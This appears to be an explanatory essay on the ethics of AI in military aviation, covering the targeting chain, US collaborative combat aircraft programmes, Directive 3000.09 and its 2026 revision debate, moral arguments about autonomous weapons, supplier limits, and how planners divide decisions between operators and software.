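# Ethical Use of AI in Air Power: Restraint, Proportionality and the Control of Escalation

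## AI in combat aircraft and air campaigns: the background

Air forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search sensor data for possible targets, to help staffs plan strikes and to fly uncrewed aircraft beside crewed fighters. Most of the newer software uses machine learning, in which engineers train a model on examples, such as labelled photographs of vehicles or large numbers of simulated dogfights, instead of writing each rule by hand. The model's performance depends on how closely the situation resembles its training, so its errors are harder to predict than those of an ordinary autopilot.

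The ethics of these systems is part of the law and morality of armed conflict, a much older subject. Commanders have long had to tell soldiers from civilians, weigh the value of a target against the harm to people living nearby, and sometimes hold fire because a shot might widen a war. AI changes how much of this work people do themselves and how fast it is done. Engineers cannot build or test for a principle such as "show restraint" until someone rewrites it as a requirement that states what the system must do, under which conditions, and what evidence would show that it does.

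### The steps of an air attack

The US military divides an attack on a fleeting target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Such a target might be a truck-mounted air-defence missile launcher that has stopped near a village.

Finding the truck means noticing it in drone or satellite images. A modern air force records more than its analysts can look at, so AI can help. An object detector draws a box around the vehicle and attaches a label and a score, such as "launcher, 0.87". The score can be read as the probability that the label is correct only if engineers have compared the model's scores with known cases that resemble this one. Fixing the target means establishing exactly where and what it is, and software can help by combining the image with other data, such as an intercepted radar signal. Tracking means following the truck as it moves. The typical tracking error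 is to confuse two vehicles. For example, the launcher drives under a bridge, another truck of similar size comes out first, and the tracker follows that truck under the launcher's label.

In the step American doctrine calls "target", people decide whether to attack and how. They confirm that the target is lawful and choose an aircraft and a weapon. They run a collateral damage estimate, a structured forecast of the civilian harm the strike would cause. They check their orders and then ask a commander with the authority to approve the strike, often with a lawyer available to advise. AI can assist with almost every part of this work. It can rank the target against others, propose the weapon, estimate how many people are in the nearest houses, or draft the summary the commander reads.

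The aircraft then flies to a release point and the weapon flies to the target, and software may steer either. If a bus pulls up beside the truck, people can still call off the attack until the weapon is released, and with some weapons even after that. Analysts later compare pictures from before and after the strike, a task that image-recognition models can speed up. Overhead pictures show damage to buildings far more clearly than they show who was killed inside. If engineers use these assessments to improve the targeting software, they may train it to treat a strike that killed a family as a success.

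Early errors carry through the rest of this chain. If the detector mislabels a grain lorry in the first minute, the track, the choice of weapon and the damage forecast can all be accurate and the attack will still be wrong. A commander who sees only a summary has little chance of noticing the mistake. The time available to catch such errors also varies. For fixed targets, planners commonly build the daily schedule of sorties over about three days, which gives an analyst with doubts time to go back to the original images. Against a launcher that may drive away, the whole sequence can take minutes. Combat between aircraft can be even faster, and the pilot may see the other aircraft only as a track, the moving symbol that software builds from radar and other sensor returns.

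### Three uses of AI

Public argument often runs together three kinds of software that need different requirements.

An AI decision-support system, such as the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, gathers, sorts or recommends information for people who decide on the use of force. It influences what those people see and in what order, but it does not release weapons. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can bring its recommendations close to being decisions.

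Flight software controls the aircraft itself. It holds formation, avoids collisions and manoeuvres against an opponent, as AI has done in the X-62A, a modified F-16 used for testing. It also flies collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), which are uncrewed aircraft that accompany crewed fighters and carry out delegated tasks. In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Hivemind, a program from the American company Shield AI, had flown several CCAs in formation and through tactics for fighting beyond visual range. Flight software can do harm even without authority over weapons, because an aircraft that strays across a border or passes too close to a foreign patrol can start an incident without firing.

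An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons are older than modern AI. Harpy, an Israeli drone with a warhead, searches an area for radar signals and dives on their source. A weapon with a very simple sensor can be autonomous in this sense, because the definition depends on which steps the machine performs without an operator, not how sophisticated it is.

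A single CCA might combine these functions by receiving a ranked list of tracks from a decision-support system, flying itself into position, and launching a missile that homes on the target with its own radar. Asking whether the aircraft is "autonomous" is therefore not very useful. A requirement has to name the function: who or what identified the track, who chose it, who ordered the shot, and what could still stop it.

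### Legal and ethical terms

Philosophers and lawyers separate the ethics of going to war from the ethics of fighting it. The rules on going to war (*jus ad bellum*) concern whether a state may use force. Under the United Nations Charter, it may do so in self-defence against an armed attack or with the authority of the Security Council. The rules on fighting (*jus in bello*), whose legal form is international humanitarian law, govern conduct during an armed conflict and bind aggressor and defender alike. Most legal requirements for a targeting system come from the rules on fighting, but these rules are not enough to control escalation. An uncrewed fighter that shoots down a foreign patrol aircraft when tensions are high could hit a purely military target, harm no civilians, and still start a war that neither government wanted.

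Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A military objective is something that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage, so a bridge can be a military objective on Monday and no longer be one by Friday. Recognising a bridge in a photograph therefore does little to establish whether it is a military objective.

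The proportionality rule prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Lawyers judge the attacker by what a reasonable commander would have expected beforehand, so a bad outcome alone does not prove a breach. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and no treaty provides a formula for weighing one against the other. A collateral damage estimate quantifies the expected harm, but someone must still judge the military advantage and whether the harm is excessive. The law on going to war also uses the term proportionality, for a separate limit on the overall scale of a state's self-defence.

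Precautions in attack are the duties to verify targets, reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. They matter to designers because nobody can carry out the duty to suspend an attack without being able to reach the weapon in time.

Rules of engagement are orders stating when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. Governments often make them stricter than the law requires for policy reasons, so a pilot may have a lawful target in range but no permission to shoot. Restraint means holding back force that is available and may be lawful. A system can therefore comply with humanitarian law in every engagement and still fail to meet a requirement of restraint.

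Escalation is a rise in the scale or intensity of a conflict. Leaders sometimes choose it, and may have good reason to. Escalation is unwarranted when responsible leaders did not intend it or the facts do not justify it. If an aircraft fires without an order, any resulting escalation is unintended. If a president orders a strike because software has reported a raid that is not happening, the president intends the escalation, but the facts do not justify it. Requiring a human to make the final decision guards against the unordered shot but does not by itself protect against the false report.

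Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave as its makers claim. Safety engineers set out the justification in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in stated conditions. The conditions matter because they help make a claim testable. Tests can support the claim that an aircraft releases no missile without an operator's order while its datalink is working, but not the claim that AI will not cause a war, at least in that form.

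### Combat aviation in December 2026

In June 2026 the US Air Force moved its CCA programme from competing prototypes toward production. It awarded contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42 and to Anduril for the FQ-44, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. It plans to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in all. Each should cost under roughly $30 million, less than a third of the price of an F-35 fighter, and planned missions include strikes, reconnaissance and jamming, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Aviation Week reported that the production award was to follow in fiscal 2027, after Congress had passed the budget. The aircraft now in testing are prototypes, marked by a Y in their names.

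The U.S. Air Force buys the software that flies these aircraft separately from the airframes. Six companies are eligible to supply it, and three of them (Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) are competing for the first version, with a choice due by summer 2027. A government-owned software standard lets the service move one company's program onto another company's airframe, which is sensible purchasing but complicates assurance. A test of an FQ-44 with one vendor's software is weak evidence of how the same airframe will behave with another vendor's software or after an update, so an assurance case has to name the software version it covers. The contract also ties part of the licence fee to operators' feedback and combat performance, but the Air Force did not say in its announcement whether correctly holding fire counts as performance.

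A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in California in April, a reminder that flight software is a safety matter. General Atomics paused test flights for about six weeks and resumed them in May with a software fix, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

Both types have since fired a missile. In July a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. According to Anduril's account in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), the company's Lattice software took in a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired. In November a YFQ-42A launched the same kind of missile from an internal weapons bay. Minadeo's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) notes that both shots were at a "digital target", a simulated aircraft in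 real airspace. The tests are good evidence that a person's order can reach a missile through a datalink, but they provide no evidence about target identification, because there was no chance that the simulated target was actually an airliner.

Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s have flown from Nevada to Florida to begin a harder trial. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported on 3 December that they will join crewed fighters in a mock offensive for the first time during Emerald Flag, a large exercise. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, of the unit preparing CCAs for service, expected lessons about pilots' trust in the aircraft and about simpler questions such as "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?" The Air Force told Minadeo that it would release only "limited details" afterwards, so outsiders may not learn much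 about anything that goes wrong.

Other countries are working on similar aircraft. Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing, is ahead of the American pair in one respect, having hit a real target drone with an AIM-120 in December 2025, according to Breaking Defense. In mid-2026 it flew with an American F-15EX fighter in the Pacific exercise Valiant Shield, as D'Urso reports in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together* (2026). Britain is at a much earlier stage. The Royal Air Force has a requirement called StormFighter, and in July 2026 BAE Systems unveiled a design for it, the carrier-capable Brontanax (Shephard, *FIA 2026*, 2026). Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, said the new aircraft would serve crewed fighters as both "guardian angel" and "attack dog" (Aviation Week, *Royal Air Force's CCA Program Will Be 'Attack Dog' For Crewed Fighters*, 2026). Those two roles would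 call for quite different rules of engagement.

### What the Air Force's promise leaves to software

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the release on the July firing, states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". This commitment covers only the CCA programme; Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons is separate. In the same release, Gen. Dale White, who oversees the service's major weapons programmes, said the tests showed that CCAs "can execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

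The two statements are compatible if a person decides that a particular aircraft is to be shot down and software does the rest. That still leaves much to the software. It may build the track and propose what the track represents. It may choose the path to a firing position, which can look to the other side like the start of an attack. It may also pick the moment of launch, and the target may turn for home in the seconds or minutes between the order and the launch.

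Whether the promise holds depends on the parameters, which the Air Force did not define in the release. If the pilot designates one track and says "engage", the machine carries out a human's choice of target. If the pilot instead authorises fire on any hostile aircraft that enters a block of sky in the next ten minutes, a person has still made a decision, but the software selects the target, and the aircraft meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system. Early plans favoured the narrower kind of order. In 2022 Brig. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, then a senior planner, imagined an airman going through the possible targets and saying "live, live, die" (DefenseScoop, 2022). Plans for jamming were less settled. Another officer, named Jobe, said only that an airman might have to approve some uses of such non-explosive tools, and the 2026 promise covers only weapons. A requirement should also cover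 jamming, because blinding another state's radar in a crisis can look like the start of an attack.

The promise also assumes that a person will have time to decide. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that F-22 pilots are to be the first to direct CCAs from the air, and that in October one of them gave an FQ-44 "high-level directives" in flight. It is unclear how many aircraft one pilot will command. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) notes that past proposals ranged from three to eight. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned at a conference in December that the load on operators was already "literally overwhelming". Cropsey proposed making the choice simple and intuitive for whoever has to make it. Software would have to do that simplifying, so a pilot directing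 several aircraft with only seconds to decide would be relying on the software's version of events when giving consent.

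## Choosing the ethical standard the system must meet

A programme office that wants its uncrewed fighter to behave ethically can work from several official documents. Those from Washington, London and Brussels state much the same values, but they differ more in the work they require of the office before the aircraft enters service.

### What the official frameworks oblige a programme to do

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. "Responsible" means people exercise appropriate judgment and remain answerable for the AI. "Equitable" means staff take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. "Traceable" means the relevant people understand the technology and can audit its data and design. "Reliable" means each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and testers check its safety and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. "Governable" means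 the system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. Reliability comes closest to an engineering duty because the programme must write down what the AI is for. None of the five sets a test or threshold, so it would be hard to prove that a programme had broken one.

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), adds requirements to these values. Designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must also show that the weapon completes each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get further input from the operator. The display must make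 clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. The rule on time and area is probably the document's most useful one for controlling escalation, because a designer can turn it directly into limits on where and for how long an aircraft may fight.

The directive also requires three top officials to approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development, and a slightly different group of three to approve it again before fielding. The system must be reviewed again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets change substantially. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, are exempt from review. So are supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against materiel targets, such as incoming missiles.

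A CCA programme's obligations therefore depend on which modes it builds. If the aircraft can fire only at tracks a pilot has picked, it needs no senior review. Adding a mode in which it picks its own targets inside a block of sky triggers the review, unless a defensive exemption covers that mode. This gives a programme a reason to describe its weapon as semi-autonomous, and the loose boundary makes that easy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the directive gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example of a target group without explaining how tightly bounded a group must be. Its test case is a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The same could happen in the air if a pilot authorised an attack on four fighters that then split up among other traffic, so a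 requirement should state when the original permission lapses.

The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. This excludes most AI decision-support systems, although they may influence a strike more than the missile does. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon system to any software agent that can select and engage targets without an operator. The change would cover software that commands a group of drones, but still not a program that ranks targets for a commander who approves nearly all of them.

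Britain published its own five principles in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence set rules for applying them in JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI. Each defence organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams assess ethical risks early, keep the assessment up to date and refer serious risks upward for a decision. A British team therefore has to produce documents that an inspector can ask to see. JSP 936 sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so the people who sign off must judge how much is too much.

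NATO's six principles, adopted in 2021, are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Member states run their own weapons programmes, so the list serves mainly as a shared vocabulary. It is useful when one ally's aircraft will fly under another ally's commander and the two air forces have to agree on what "governable" means.

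None of the three lists of principles mentions escalation. The stated purpose of Directive 3000.09 is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, which covers a weapon firing without an order but does much less about a system giving a false report. An American programme must follow the directive anyway. It would do well to borrow the British risk record too, and will have to write its own requirements on escalation.

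### From "governable" to a pass mark

Under the principle of governability, a system must notice and avoid effects that nobody intended, and people must be able to break off its action or switch it off if it misbehaves. Neither requirement is yet specific enough to test. Because an aircraft's computer cannot simply be switched off in flight, designers first have to define a safe state for deactivation, such as locking the weapons and flying to a holding area well away from any border.

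They can then write requirements such as those below. The figures are illustrations.

| Ability | Design requirement | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengage on command | After a stop order, the aircraft locks its weapons, turns for the holding area and confirms both | Weapon releases after the aircraft has received the order | None in 2,995 trials |
| Disengage promptly | The aircraft confirms the lock quickly enough for the operator to rely on it | Time from the operator's order to the confirmation | Two seconds or less in 99% of trials |
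| Detect unintended behaviour | The aircraft warns the operator when it leaves its area or when a track may have switched to another object | Share of planted faults that bring a warning within three seconds; false alarms | At least 95% of faults; no more than one false alarm in ten flight hours |

If the chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a thousand, this chance falls just below 5% at 2,995 trials. That many trials without a failure therefore support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below one in a thousand. Showing that the rate is below one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

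No air force will fly thousands of sorties to test a stop order, so most of the trials will have to run on the ground, with the real flight computer connected to a simulator. The programme then needs separate evidence that the simulator behaves like the aircraft. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three thousand stop orders sent over a perfect datalink provide little evidence about how the system will behave when the datalink is jammed.

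Someone also has to decide what failure rate is acceptable, such as one in a thousand, and that is an ethical decision even when the figure appears in an engineering table. The acceptable rate depends on how often the operator will need the stop order and what happens if it fails. A late stop over a test range wastes a missile, but near a foreign patrol it could start a war. The person who sets the figure should sign for it and record the reasons. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is working on benchmarks for translating values into measurements in this way.

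The warning requirement is the hardest to satisfy. Testers can plant only the faults they have thought of, and a system tuned to catch all of them may raise so many alarms that operators start ignoring them. The pass mark therefore limits false alarms as well as missed faults.

An aircraft could pass all of these tests and still carry out a mistaken order perfectly. If the operator and the software both believe that an airliner is a bomber, nobody will press stop. Governability lets people correct the machine once they know something is wrong, so the programme needs separate requirements for detecting errors.

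### Directive 3000.09 after the June memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. No announcement or text of a revised directive had been made public by early December, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or what it changed. The January 2023 text is the safest public baseline. A programme should cite that version by date, check whether a newer one has replaced it before signing a contract, and set out in advance how it would handle a change.

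The memorandum gives some idea of the intended direction. It blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI, and it orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for reliable, robust, steerable and controllable systems and for standard testing methods within 120 days. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Including outcomes is useful because a programme that took the definition seriously would have to track what happened after a strike as well as whether the stop order worked.

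The government justifies speed by citing competition and the need to protect lives. The White House argues that rivals are already fielding autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight, and that AI can protect American troops and make operations precise enough to spare civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new four-star Autonomous Warfare Command in September because military purchasing was not keeping up with the technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). CSIS adds that Russia learns from every engagement its autonomous drones fight in Ukraine, and that the United States cannot learn as fast by deliberating. Losing a crewed aircraft can also require a large rescue effort. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the mission to rescue its two-person crew took 155 aircraft.

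These are good reasons to experiment early, but weaker reasons to cut the testing between an exercise and a real patrol. CSIS recommends experimenting early in the military's own exercises, where mistakes do less harm.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, raised that concern a week after the memorandum. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision could lead to attacks on friendly forces and on civilians in countries that host American bases. He added that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident, in the hope that the host government would then close its bases or airspace to American forces. Tests that leave out deception would miss this danger. Gallego asked the Pentagon to answer by 26 June whether it had assessed the threat, whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and what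 safeguards covered decision-support systems.

Gallego had received no reply when the news site NOTUS took up the story. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who said that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That describes the 2023 text poorly, since it does not require a human in the loop for every engagement and sets out an approval route for weapons that select and engage targets without one. It requires appropriate human judgment, a phrase with no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the United States left the phrase vague on purpose because the right level of judgment changes with the weapon and the setting. The 2023 text also sets no single number of seconds or checks that would count as enough.

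Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that the text was meant to adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about an update, because the military wants weapons that work. That motive is real, but it protects better against failures that commanders can see. They will soon notice a missile that misses, but they may never learn that the software made people less likely to hold fire when they should.

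What programmes do matters as much as the text of the ethical principles. In October the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported on the Pentagon's AI projects. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials acknowledged that AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. Because the existence of a policy is very weak evidence that anyone followed it, an assurance case that cites the principles should show what the team did to meet them.

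### Human judgment in the defence bill

Congress has been considering whether to turn some of this policy into law, which a defence secretary could not rewrite in 90 days. It would do so through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" into law, along with the directive's review process. Operators would have to be able to supervise each system, intervene, end an engagement and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. AI could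 not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Much of the text came from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and other parts came from a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, published as the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate set of design and safety rules in the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026).

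The draft is more specific about equipment than about judgment. A programme could install every control and keep every record on the committee's list and still give a person only four seconds and a one-line summary to make a decision. NOTUS similarly criticised the text for not spelling out what human judgment would look like. The record of near misses may do more for restraint than the general language. When an aircraft almost fires at the wrong track, the incident causes no damage and makes no news, but it gives engineers the evidence they need to judge how the aircraft will behave in a crisis. Enforcement is also a weak point, because the committee would rely on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds, Liang notes.

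The House committee approved a sparer version on 5 June, which would direct the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates its directive but leave the details to the Pentagon. In late October, in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), Allison McManus was still urging Congress to include firm limits. The two chambers released further versions on 8 December with differences left to settle, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). It is still uncertain whether the Senate committee's wording on human judgment will become law. A programme can adopt the Senate committee's controls voluntarily, and most of them are sensible, but it should not yet describe them as legal duties.

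### The moral arguments

Official standards assume that AI has a proper place in war. Whether it does, and how much authority it should have, depends on moral arguments that these standards mostly leave out.

David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who was a principal planner of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, argues that AI can make force more discriminate. The history of air power gives this some support, since better sensors and guidance have let air forces destroy a single building where their predecessors bombed a district. Software that compares thousands of images might detect a bus that a tired analyst misses, or show that a smaller weapon would be enough. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that a machine has no need to protect itself, so it can wait for better information when a frightened soldier would shoot first. This bears directly on restraint, because an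 air force can let the enemy shoot first far more easily when the aircraft at risk has no pilot on board.

Precision helps only if the target is the right one. NOTUS reported that early in the war in Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data, reportedly out of date, listed as a military facility. Total harm can also rise even when each strike does less harm. If software halves the expected civilian deaths in each strike and commanders then order three times as many strikes, total deaths rise by half. Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes killing easier, and so makes it easier to go to war.

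Deptula's claim can at least be tested. Investigators could give the same cases to crews with and without the software, including some where they should hold fire, and count the errors. They would also need to track how many strikes commanders order once the software is in service. The White House relies on the same claim about sparing civilians but offers no figures for it.

In the 2007 article *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow raises a different objection. Sparrow argues that fighting justly requires that someone can fairly answer for wrongful deaths. Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned of its limits, and they could not foresee everything a learning machine would do. The commander who sent it did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice. Punishing the machine would make no sense. Sparrow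 concludes that it is wrong to use the weapon if nobody can fairly bear the responsibility. The article compares such machines to child soldiers, who act independently enough to escape their commanders' control but cannot bear full responsibility for what they do.

One reply to Sparrow's argument is that commanders already answer for risks they cannot control in detail. An officer who fires inaccurate rockets at a town is responsible for the harm even without knowing where each one would land. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller made the related argument in 2016 that society can set a level of reliability that a weapon must reach, much as it does for bridges. Anyone who fields a weapon below that level is to blame for the deaths it causes. If the weapon meets the standard, the deaths it causes may be terrible accidents for which no one is to blame, as already happens in war. This approach works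 best when people know how often the weapon fails and in what conditions. They often don't know this for a model used in situations unlike its training data, so Sparrow's argument still largely holds in those cases.

A programme can narrow the gap by naming who approved the training data, who accepted the failure rate, who chose the target and who could have stopped the shot. Naming people is not enough, because an operator may take the blame for a system over which they had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone". The Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". That is fair to the operator only if they had enough information, time and authority to decide otherwise. A programme can require all three, and the records that the Senate committee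 wants would let an investigator check for them after an incident.

Other critics would object even if the machines made fewer mistakes than people. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a human being should not die by the decision of a machine that cannot understand what it is doing. On this view, a person is entitled to have another person weigh whether they should die, and software that matches them to a pattern fails to treat them as a person. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand made the same argument to NOTUS, saying that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm."

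The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that dignity separates these weapons from others. The victims of an artillery barrage also die without anyone considering them individually, and it is hard to see how putting a sensor in the shell makes the wrong worse. The dignity of the people whom a more accurate machine would have spared also matters. Defenders of the argument can answer that the indignities already found in war do not justify making them standard procedure. Better data is unlikely to settle this dispute, because the dignity objection does not depend on error rates. The objection has almost no force against software that shoots down an incoming missile, more when the target is a crewed aircraft, and most when a machine selects individual people on the ground.

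For now, a programme office can act without settling the philosophical dispute by requiring a named person to choose every target that has people in or near it, and reserving machine selection for objects such as missiles and empty drones. This meets most of the dignity objection and keeps someone accountable. An aircraft that lost its datalink would have to leave some lawful targets alone, but that seems acceptable while nobody has shown that software chooses targets with people in or near them better than people do. Such evidence would give those who care mainly about saving lives a reason to reconsider, but not those who share Heyns's view.

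### Whether a supplier may impose its own limits

The standard also depends on who has the right to set it. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang describes as "unprecedented coercive actions", including designating the company a supply-chain risk. A California court found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one, accepting that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The appeals ruling still stood in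 mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The June memorandum goes beyond this dispute. In it, the White House ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which troops depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though limited waivers are allowed. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* notes that a company could not withdraw a deployed model even if it had safety concerns.

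The government has a strong argument for control in wartime because voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. A pilot also should not discover in combat that a supplier has changed its mind. The supplier's best argument is that the people who trained a model may know better than the buyer whether it is reliable enough to choose targets. A company also has a moral claim not to build something it considers wrong, and it can act on that claim by declining the contract.

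The supplier and the government can avoid most of the conflict by agreeing on the limits before delivery. The supplier can state which uses it considers its model unfit for and show the test results. The government can then write those limits into its requirements, buy from someone else, or overrule the warning and have a named official sign for the decision. A hidden refusal or a remote off switch is much harder to defend, because it makes the aircraft less predictable for the people who have to control it. But the memorandum's ban also prohibits a supplier from disabling the model if it discovers a dangerous fault after delivery, so the contract needs to guarantee that, within hours, the supplier's warning reaches an officer with the authority to ground the aircraft.

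## Dividing decisions between people and machines

An officer can answer for a decision only if everyone knows the decision is theirs. Air forces make this clear for human crews through a chain of written orders, and an uncrewed combat aircraft has to fit into the same chain.

### How intent becomes an order

In the American system, a combatant commander, who runs operations across a region such as the Middle East, first states the purpose of an operation. The purpose might be to protect refuelling tankers without widening a war. *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies* (Hurley, 2026) describes how planners then turn this intent into orders. They write the rules of engagement and special instructions on practical matters such as return routes and the codes friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. The air operations directive sets priorities.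 Lawyers help with the drafting, and the planners are responsible for keeping the orders within the law of armed conflict.

These documents work because human crews fill in the gaps. A pilot with orders to protect tankers understands that chasing a fleeing fighter deep into another country would defeat the purpose, even if the orders don't forbid it. A pilot who gets conflicting instructions can ask which matters more.

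Software acts on the order it receives, so planners have to write out much of what a pilot would infer. Hurley wants orders that both people and machines can read, and wants them checked twice before the aircraft acts on them. The first check is for typing errors and gaps, and the second is for contradictions and missing conditions. "Stay on station until the tanker leaves" is well formed, but it fails the second check if the aircraft has no way to detect when the tanker has left. "Protect the tankers" and "stay south of the river" conflict when a threat appears to the north, unless the order states which takes priority.

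The best current language models can often resolve such ambiguities from context as people do, though Hurley writes that they cannot. Planners still should not rely on this ability, because they cannot approve in advance an interpretation that a model will make in flight. It would be safer for the software to interpret the order on the ground. Planners could then review its interpretation as a map and a list of permitted actions, and see what the aircraft would do in a few awkward cases.

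### Hurley's proposal

Hurley, a US Air Force major and F-15 instructor pilot who spent a year at DARPA, divides authority by how far an action's effects reach. Planners keep control of actions whose effects go beyond the immediate fight, such as changing the planned time of an attack, setting the level of risk the mission may accept, and using radars and radios. Other aircraft may be relying on the planned timing, and a radar that comes on early can reveal where a force is and what it intends.

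Pilots and other operators keep the decisions that affect only the immediate fight. They also declare a contact hostile and give clearance to fire. The uncrewed aircraft may contribute sensor data to the identification, but it makes neither decision.

Hurley rejects the popular idea of human-machine "teaming" because a team can seem to share responsibility. Hurley instead adopts the ethicist Heather Roff's idea of augmentation, in which the machine extends what a person can do and the person remains responsible. Part of the concern is for operators, who may suffer moral injury if they feel responsible for a wrongful killing that a machine carried out. Moral injury is the lasting distress that can follow from acts that violate a person's deepest beliefs.

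Three variables determine how much a planner can safely delegate. The first is how well operators understand what the aircraft will do and where it is likely to fail. Operators need practice in the air to learn this. Air Force officials told Congress's researchers in 2024 that training with CCAs would take place virtually, which would save money, but Hurley argues that simulators cannot reproduce all the friction and surprises of live flight. A programme could measure operators' understanding by showing them a situation, asking what the aircraft will do next, and scoring their answers.

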